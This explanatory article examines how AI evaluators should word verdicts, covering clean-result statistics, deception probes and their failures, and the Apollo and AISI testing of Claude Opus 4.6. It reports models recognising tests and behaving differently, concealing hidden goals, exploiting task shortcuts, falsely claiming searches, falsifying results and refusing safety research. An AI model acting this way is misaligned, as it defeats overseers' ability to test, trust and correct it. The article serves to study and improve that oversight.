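# AI evaluation verdicts that report match, drift or unverifiable instead of certifying safety

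## What is an evaluation verdict, and what is it a verdict about?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an artificial intelligence system. An evaluator gives the system questions, tasks or attacks, records what it does, and draws a conclusion about what it can do or how it tends to behave. Developers test their own models before release, and government institutes and private firms also test some of them. Companies and governments rely partly on the results to make major decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts.

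An evaluation verdict is the short conclusion an evaluator reports, such as "pass", "safe" or "low risk", for people who have to act on the evaluation but have no time for the raw data. Such a verdict can amount to certification, a declaration that a system meets a standard or is safe, on which others may rely. A more modest verdict states only how the system compares with a reference, such as a specification, a developer's claim or the measured behaviour of an earlier version. The verdict is *match* if the system agrees with the reference within a tolerance fixed before testing, *drift* if it differs by more than that, and *unverifiable* if the evidence cannot support either conclusion, in which case the evaluator states the reason. These three words are shorthand, and published schemes use their own labels, such as pass, fail and indeterminate.

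The choice between the two kinds of verdict matters now because six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed under an accord with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Other people will act on how those auditors word their findings.

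### Measurement, claim, verdict, decision

Suppose a developer states that its model refuses to help people break into others' accounts, and that the model refused 95% of such requests in the developer's own tests. A bank uses this model for customer service. The bank's checking tool sends the deployed model 1,000 requests of the same kind and counts 940 refusals.

The count is the measurement. It holds for those requests on that day, and the only judgement it involves is what counts as a refusal. The claim is the wider statement that somebody wants the count to support, in this case that the model still refuses what its developer says it refuses. The verdict reports how well the evidence supports the claim. The decision is whether the bank then carries on, adds its own filter, or takes the service down.

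The same 940 refusals can be reported under different labels. As a score, they are 94%. They are a "pass" if the pass mark is 90%. They are "safe" if the evaluator infers that a model with this refusal rate will do no serious harm to the bank's customers or anyone else. The comparison verdicts depend on the reference, the tolerance and chance, since a sample of 1,000 leaves the model's underlying refusal rate anywhere between about 92.5% and 95.5%. With a tolerance of three points around the developer's 95%, that whole range is inside the limits and the verdict is match. If the developer had published 99%, the whole range would be outside the limits at the same tolerance, and the verdict would be drift. With the original 95% and a tolerance of one point, the range crosses the lower limit, so the verdict is unverifiable because the sample was too small. Evaluators can draw these lines by other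 rules, but any rule needs information beyond the count.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) draws part of the same distinction. Its glossary uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement about whether evidence supports a claim. It recommends that reports state which claim the test was for and what evidence there is that the result is valid. In one of its examples, METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. The first-pass estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both estimates came from the same runs, but the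 second left out successes that the reviewers judged not to support the claim. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on attack success rates, uses the standard term for this issue, "validity", which means the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure.

A verdict is also separate from the decision it informs. On its first anniversary, the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, stated that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. It offered governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. Separating the two makes sense because a decision to release or restrict a system also depends on things that no test of the model measures, such as the benefits of using it and the drawbacks of waiting.

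### What "safe" asserts and what "match" asserts

"Safe" is a claim about future harm, in conditions the evaluator has mostly not seen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three requirements for inferring such a claim from test results. The test needs enough trials to separate a real difference from sampling noise. Its inputs have to represent what the system will meet in use. Good performance also has to extend beyond the particular prompts in the test, so that passing is evidence of an underlying property rather than of having learned to pass. The bank's tool might meet the first requirement. It does little to meet the second, because real attackers will word their requests differently, and almost nothing to meet the third.

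The gap between test and use is well documented. In one study that Bengio and colleagues review, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further, on narrower material) to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues also warn that failing to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. This is why engineers who want to call a system safe usually write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. Test results are one input to that argument.

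An evaluator who reports "match" claims much less. They need enough data and a like-for-like comparison, but they don't have to predict who will use the system or what harm those users might do. The verdict covers only the behaviour tested, in the configuration tested. For example, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful, then asked it questions about whether it would take more resources or autonomy than its task required. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a reference version trained only on correct advice. With the reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the reference version did. An evaluator who tested the model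 only with reasoning on would have been correct to report a match, but a customer who ran it with reasoning off would have learned nothing from that verdict.

Kaplan's experiments also include a refusal test close to the bank's. The original model refused 87% of a set of 35 harmful requests, a version trained on correct medical advice refused 79%, and a version trained entirely on harmful advice refused 62%. The last model had therefore drifted by 25 points from the original and by 16 from the version trained on correct advice. Kaplan uses the version trained on correct advice as the reference in the main comparisons, because any fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour, and comparing two fine-tuned versions isolates what the harmful advice added. A bank that had bought the original model would reasonably want to use the original as the reference. The fall from 87% to 79% could reasonably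 be reported as "unverifiable", because with only 35 questions the test could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Reporting a match would be a mistake, because a test this weak can't show that the model's behaviour stayed the same.

Comparison also matters to certification. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) split any claim that a system has some property into two assertions. The first is that some configuration had the property when an evaluator tested it. The second is that people who now use the system under the same name are reaching that configuration. Companies that host models change the weights, instructions, filters and serving software without changing the name, so the second assertion can become false while the first stays true. *Silent Updates* (2026) makes the related point that the system described in the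 compliance documents may not be the one customers get.

To see how stable model names are, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of the "fingerprint" codes that OpenAI attached to responses from six model names between March and May 2026. The most stable name, a dated snapshot of the kind that researchers and auditors widely treat as fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223. OpenAI does not publicly document exactly what the codes mean, so a new code does not prove that the system's behaviour has changed. But an auditor cannot rely on the name alone, and a user in May can learn very little from a certificate issued in March unless somebody has checked that the system still matches the one the auditor tested.

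### Two limits of a comparison

A system can match a reference that is itself bad. If the developer reports that the model refuses 95% of break-in requests, the model helps with one in twenty, and a match confirms that the deployed model helps about that often. Drift can also be an improvement. With a tolerance of three percentage points, a model that starts refusing 99% of those requests has drifted, and so has one that drops to 91%.

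An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, illustrates both limits. The update made the model unusually agreeable and averse to conflict. OpenAI rolled it back within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. A tool that used the agreeable version as its reference would have reported a match while the fault lasted and drift once OpenAI had fixed it.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, builds the second limit into its measure of drift between one version of a system and the next. In simplified notation:

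$$D = P(\text{new}(x) \neq \text{old}(x))$$

Here old(*x*) and new(*x*) are the types of outcome that the two versions produce for a request *x*, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human, and *P* is the probability when *x* is drawn at random from a given mix of requests. *D* is therefore the share of requests on which the two versions produce different types of outcome. When *D* is above zero, the framework calls for inspecting the requests whose outcomes changed, since some of the changes may be improvements. *D* can detect changes that don't show up in overall rates. If an update makes the bank's model comply with 50 requests it used to refuse, and refuse 50 others it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same, but *D* is 10%. *D* does not detect worse answers to the same questions, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

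Deciding whether a change is good or bad therefore requires a second judgement, about the reference itself. Certification is meant to include that judgement, while a comparison verdict leaves it to someone else.

### How often a verdict is right

Verdicts can also be wrong, and medicine has standard terms for how often this happens. As an invented example, suppose the checking tool examines 1,000 deployed models, 100 of which have drifted, and for now assume it always returns either drift or match.

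| Tool's verdict | Really drifted | Not drifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Match | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of drifted models that the tool detects, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unchanged models that it reports as a match, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Someone who receives a verdict wants to know its predictive value, which is how likely it is to be true. Of the 125 models with a drift verdict, 80 have drifted, so the positive predictive value is 64%. Of the 875 models with a match verdict, 855 are unchanged, so the negative predictive value is about 98%.

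Predictive values depend on the base rate, the share of models that had drifted before testing (medical authors call it prevalence). *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, while predictive values change as a condition becomes rarer or more common. If only 20 of the 1,000 models had drifted, the same tool would raise 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so a drift verdict would be right about a quarter of the time. A match verdict would be right 99.6% of the time, but declaring every model unchanged without testing any would be right 98% of the time.

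The likelihood ratio measures what the test adds to what was already known. It is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For a drift verdict here it is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, whatever the base rate. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, which is the 64% in the table. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is no evidence. Kaur gives the AI example of an attack method that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and equally often against safe ones, so its result is no evidence of which kind the tester faced.

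A good test can settle little by itself. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a glaucoma scan with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity, which give a positive result a likelihood ratio of 20. In a population where 2.5% of people have the disease, a positive scan raises a patient's probability of having it to just over one in three. If the patient also has raised eye pressure (ratio 6.25) and an abnormal optic disc (ratio 20), the probability rises above 98%. Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that the three tests err independently, which evaluators of AI should not take for granted when several tests share the same prompts or the same automated grader.

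Likelihood ratios also work for tests with more than two results, so match, drift and unverifiable can each have one. If drifted models were found unverifiable twice as often as unchanged ones, an unverifiable verdict would have a ratio of 2 and would be weak evidence of drift.

All of these figures require a set of cases where the truth is known. For drift, an evaluator can create such cases by deliberately altering a model, as Kaplan did. For "safe", the table would have to separate cases that went on to cause serious harm from those that did not, and there are hardly any known cases of rare harms.

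People can rely too heavily on a verdict even when its error rates are known. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a duty to limit reliance to what the evidence warrants. The duty applies to claims that an interface conveys as well as to written ones, so it would cover a green tick beside the word "match". It is hard to meet because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in a study of hiring software called *Michael is better than Mehmet*, distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the bank's staff see "match" and stop reading customer complaints. In a commission error, they wrongly follow the system's output, as when they see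 "drift" and undo an update that had made the model safer. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and an unverifiable verdict leaves its reader with the same kind of extra work.

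## How much can a clean test result say about safety?

A clean result is a test run in which the evaluator saw no instance of the harmful behaviour. Suppose the bank's tool sends 299 break-in requests and the model refuses them all. The model's true rate of harmful answers could still be above zero. A model that helps with one such request in 500 would refuse all 299 more often than not. The bank can, however, work out how high the rate could be before a clean run would be surprising.

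### The rule of three

If each request independently draws a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* requests come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is therefore the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

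The last step holds because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is the rule of three: *n* clean trials put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate. With 299 clean trials, the bound is 1%. The bank can then state that harmful answers are rarer than one in a hundred, using a method that gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean the statement has a 95% probability of being true, because that probability also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

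Nobody knows where the rule originated, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, but medical authors first discussed it in 1975, and drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule accounts only for the number of patients, so investigators who never asked about headaches would get the same 3/*n* for headaches as investigators who asked every day.

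If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model at that bound that received a million such requests a day would answer about 5,700 of them harmfully.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

A bound does not tell the bank how much its opinion should move. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, comparing a harm rate that would count as elevated risk, *p_u*, with a lower one that would be acceptable, *p_s*. For *n* clean prompts it is

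$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

If the elevated rate of harmful answers is 0.001 and the acceptable rate is 0.0005, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. That lowers the probability of elevated risk from a starting probability of 50% to 43.5%. The change is small because a model with either rate would usually give no harmful answers in 520 prompts.

At higher rates the same benchmark is useful. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of elevated risk and 458 cut them tenfold. All 520 would take an even-odds reader below 7%. Kaur presents this as a reply to critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless. The number of clean trials needed rises in proportion as harm becomes rarer:

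| Clean, independent trials needed to: | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of this rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Exclude this rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of this rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The rows about odds compare each harm rate with one half as high. Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean trials do not halve its odds. The "evidential ceiling" is the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget, and rescoring or repackaging the results cannot raise it. Kaur does not claim that the rate for any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below 1.4 in 100,000, because nobody has good measurements of those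 rates.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, should want those odds cut a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean trials at a failure rate of 1%, which is easy, and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

These figures depend on setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated one. If the rival hypothesis is instead that the model never does harm, 520 clean prompts lower the probability of a 0.001 rate from 50% to 37%, which is better but still far from reassuring. The same choice explains Kaur's odd-looking finding that, with an elevated rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful answer. Both results favour the acceptable rate, because a model at the elevated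 rate would produce about five harmful answers. These tests compare two rates of harm, which is a separate question from whether the model can produce a given harmful output at all. One reproduced example is close to conclusive evidence that it can, while a clean run is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Why discrimination matters more than attack success

Benchmarks use a fixed list of prompts, whereas a red team (people or programs playing the attacker) changes its approach as it learns what works. Kaur extends the formula to red teams with two probabilities: *q*₁, that a campaign draws out harm from an unsafe model, and *q*₀, that it does so from an acceptable one. If the campaign draws out no harm, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

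With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts give at a harm rate of 0.1%. If *q*₀ rises to 0.85, the ratio is only two thirds, and five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did before. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so a developer who reports only that figure hasn't told readers how much evidence a failed attack provides. Using attacks that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones is therefore a more efficient way past the ceiling than adding prompts.

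Kaur made these rates up to illustrate the point, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring *q*₁ requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed against them. Measuring *q*₀ requires a model already known to be acceptable, which is harder to find. Evaluators can also overstate how many trials they ran, because a hundred messages from an expert, each shaped by the last reply, count as only one trial.

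### Are the trials independent?

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. If each template has 25 prompts and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 0.57%.

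A related problem arises when testers sample several responses to each prompt. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report gives only the number of prompts that drew a harmful one. Readers therefore can't calculate what share of the responses were harmful, which is what matters to users.

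Testing one answer per request can greatly understate how many requests can draw a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% drew at least one harmful answer when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The single-answer results were accurate, but they missed harmful answers that would eventually appear if many users made the same request.

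Kaur states what would overturn the sample-size boundary: a method of drawing out harm whose cost grows more slowly than one over the harm rate. Angell and colleagues offer a partial candidate. They add a vector to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that pushes it towards harmful answers, and they sample from this altered version. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

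$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *x_i* is the *i*-th of *k* sampled answers, and *h* is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is a thousand times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth. This method, known as importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed only 500 samples to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

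The method's drawbacks for an outside auditor are that it needs the model's weights and that it estimates the rate of harmful answers for only one wording of one request. When the researchers had another model reword the requests innocently, the rates changed by orders of magnitude. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from under one in a million to about one in five with the worst of 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for a user who words the request differently.

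In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour without needing the model's weights. Their method, RareTrap, finds the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, searches near them for worse, and repeats. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level of severity, and a tenth of those reach the next, the probability of reaching the second level is one in a hundred. Multiplying these fractions gave them estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. But they tested only excessively long and repetitive output, which is easy to grade by severity, and they drew prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. They state that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

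Some of the new mathematical methods can prove that a model is harmful to some degree but cannot prove that it is safe. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat a model's possible answers to a prompt as a branching tree, search for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a proven minimum. They describe this as a route to certification, but a minimum puts no upper limit on the probability of harm. If the search finds nothing, the minimum is zero, which is true for every model.

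### Do the test inputs resemble use?

Even a large clean sample bounds the harm rate only for inputs like those in the sample. If all the harm comes from requests that the test rarely or never includes, a clean result doesn't limit how much harm occurs in use. Kaur compared two standard benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmarks were written to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, so this difference doesn't make them bad. It is unknown whether they resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

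OpenAI has tested a more direct remedy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast their rates in real use, and later checked those forecasts. They also compared the method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the categories that both covered. Where a rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, the new method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the usual prompts.

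The sizes of the forecasts were less reliable. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, partly because many rates had hardly moved. Outside auditors can try the same approach with public chat logs, but the typical error then grows from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

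The rule of three also applies when test inputs are realistic. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

### Does the model behave the same when tested?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model treats a test like any other conversation. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgements.

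In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but a monitor judged that recognising one sometimes affected this model's decisions. Kaur explains that if a model detects a test and adopts one cautious policy for the whole run, we can learn little more from 100,000 clean answers than that it made that one choice.

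*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this worry as a theorem. If two models behave identically in every situation the test covers but differently elsewhere, every possible test record is equally probable for both. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and more testing of the same kind cannot tell the models apart. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, one of which is that such a pair exists. To show that such a pair can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Neither the theorem nor this demonstration shows how common such models are.

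The same paper includes a more hopeful result. Let *V* be the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour under test and its probability in use, and let *I* be the information that the model's inputs give it about which situation it is in. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

A model that cannot tell a test from real use cannot behave differently in the two, which is a reason to build tests from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues measured three signs of evaluation awareness in their simulated conversations, all the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The inequality does not rule out misbehaviour that occurs only in a situation the simulation never includes, such as when the model gains access to a new tool.

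### Claims that something is absent

Some safety claims are about a model's internal properties rather than its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, separate claims that an evaluator can break into testable parts from claims of latent absence, meaning that the model lacks some hidden property. They accept behavioural tests as adequate evidence for the first kind, which includes bounds on demographic bias, robustness to specified inputs and the presence of a capability. "The model has no hidden objective" and "the model is not deceptive" are claims of latent absence. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one, so the results cannot support the claim that no hidden objective exists.

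They call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. Their main example is California's SB-53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risk. In their reading, a meaningful report has to cover things like the absence of early signs that a model could escape control, yet the law relies on the developers' own reports. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit did best among the 21 governance instruments they reviewed, because its claims mostly stay within what tests can show. The review relies partly on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original texts.

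The argument is strongest for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. A hidden objective that showed in one conversation in a hundred could be tested for like any other rare behaviour, and a few hundred well-chosen clean trials would be strong evidence against it. Clean behavioural tests can therefore show that careless deception is unlikely, but they provide no evidence against perfect concealment.

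Defenders of current practice reply that aviation and medical devices also rely on testing and safety cases, without proof that hidden faults are absent. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, and that nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. Another reply is to surround the model with controls that limit the damage even if it is hostile, instead of trying to determine its goals. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this is useful, but it supports a claim about the controls, and a legal requirement about the model itself needs different evidence. They also concede that some regulators may knowingly settle for documented procedures because proof is unattainable. In that case, the mistake is to describe the result as if somebody had verified the required property.

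### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to the voluntary testing that outside evaluators already do before release:

- A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept such as deception from the model's activations.
- Activation patching, in which researchers replace activations at one point in the model and see whether the behaviour changes.
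- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the relevant internal structure appeared during that training.

An independent verifier would repeat each analysis on sealed hardware, judge the result against thresholds fixed beforehand, and publish whether the analysis reproduced fully, partially or not at all. Probes and small-scale patching are expected to be practical now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but running the full set of methods on the largest models is not.

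The proposed trial accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases. Its example, that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, is a testable claim about behaviour by the paper's own distinction. A successful trial would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but not that this evidence can establish the absence of a hidden objective.

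The case for probes rests largely on a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which Seth and Sankarapu cite. Its probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The probes' AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, was 0.96 to 0.999. Chance would give 0.5, and the proposed trial would require at least 0.95.

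Later work suggests that this threshold is not enough. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified results had an overall score of 0.979, but it caught far fewer falsified runs than an auditor would expect from that score alone. With the alarm set to go off on 2% of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

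Probes can also fail completely when the context changes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested models trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. When the user was on an "enterprise" tier, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. The absence of a flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.06, which is strong evidence of honesty. When the user was on a free tier, the probe caught only 2% at the same false-positive rate, so the absence of a flag has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. The paper's explanation is that the model may not believe it has the goal in that setting, in which case its denial is not a lie. If so, the probe worked correctly, but an auditor relying on it would still have missed the goal.

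Training can break a probe as well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which probes' average score on unfamiliar material, across four models, fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training had never targeted the probe. Its own experiments show that the information a probe looks for can remain in the model after the probe fails. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.000 in a setting where probes trained only on compliant ones scored near zero. Training on such a mixture requires examples of the deception in question, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective does not have. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains from matching probes to particular types of deception than from using a single universal probe. They advise organisations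 to decide which type they fear and choose a probe for it.

Results are mixed on whether internal tools help a whole investigation. *AuditBench* (2026) gave auditing agents 56 models with 14 kinds of planted hidden behaviour. Well-organised tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs did best overall, though internal tools helped with some models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models used for clinical questions. All three internal tools tested helped an auditing agent find racial biases, but one of them, which alters the model's activations, made the agent worse at finding age biases. In both studies the researchers knew what they had hidden and could score the auditors against it. An auditor of a commercial model has no such record to check against. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if internal evidence cannot be made reproducible, governments should narrow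 the claims they ask developers to support.

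## What do AI evaluators report when they cannot reach a conclusion?

Evaluators who test commercial models before release have run into these problems, and some have publicly reported that they could not reach a conclusion.

### Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, received an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26. Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests, summarises Apollo's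 findings in one paragraph that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. The paragraph ends by stating that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

Apollo in effect gave its clean result a likelihood ratio of 1. That is slightly too strict, because the tests would probably have caught a model misaligned enough to misbehave even in obvious tests. But it makes sense as a warning to readers, because most people would have been reassured by a true report that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment.

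The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did report a clean result in the same card. It spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot of the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally, and found no instances. It then listed reasons for caution. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it, or behave differently because it recognised the test. The institute had also tried only a limited number of scenarios. It published figures on how well the model recognised tests, alongside those for two earlier Anthropic models:

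| Share of cases in which the model: | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an evaluation unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the evaluation out of a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluations about a fifth as often as Opus 4.5 did, yet it was better at spotting them when the institute asked. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen. The pair test is the most informative of these measures because a model that guessed would be right half the time. The 45.5% is harder to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real conversations for tests. Anthropic found similar evidence in its own analysis and described the model as "not consistently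 forthright" about its awareness.

Apollo found that the model often voiced awareness of being evaluated, but it mentioned evaluations in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions. Apollo and the institute used different tests and may have had different checkpoints, which could explain the gap. Either way, evaluators can't assume that a low rate in someone else's tests will hold in their own.

The wording of the two entries affected how Anthropic used them. Anthropic wrote that the institute's findings "largely corroborate" its internal analysis, but introduced Apollo's work by acknowledging that the results were not conclusive. Neither evaluator had seen serious misbehaviour from the model, which was good at recognising tests. Apollo's wording made it very hard for anyone to count its result as support. But the institute's entry, unlike Apollo's, has the advantage of including figures that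 let readers judge for themselves how far to discount the clean result.

Anthropic went ahead with the release, deploying the model under AI Safety Level 3, one of its graded sets of precautions. It had published the card by February 6, eleven days after Apollo received the second checkpoint. The card's abstract describes Opus 4.6 as "a well-aligned model". Anthropic had other evidence for this, including about 2,400 automated investigations of the model's behaviour, so Apollo's lack of a verdict doesn't contradict it. But Apollo's testing was meant to be an outside check on that kind of evidence, and Anthropic did not wait for a test that worked. METR (2026) provided some outside scrutiny after the release by reviewing Anthropic's separate report on the model's sabotage risk, starting with a version dated February 11.

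### What bad behaviour shows when a model suspects a test

Apollo's reasoning applies to good behaviour. An incident at the UK institute in July 2026 shows why evaluators shouldn't extend it to bad behaviour.

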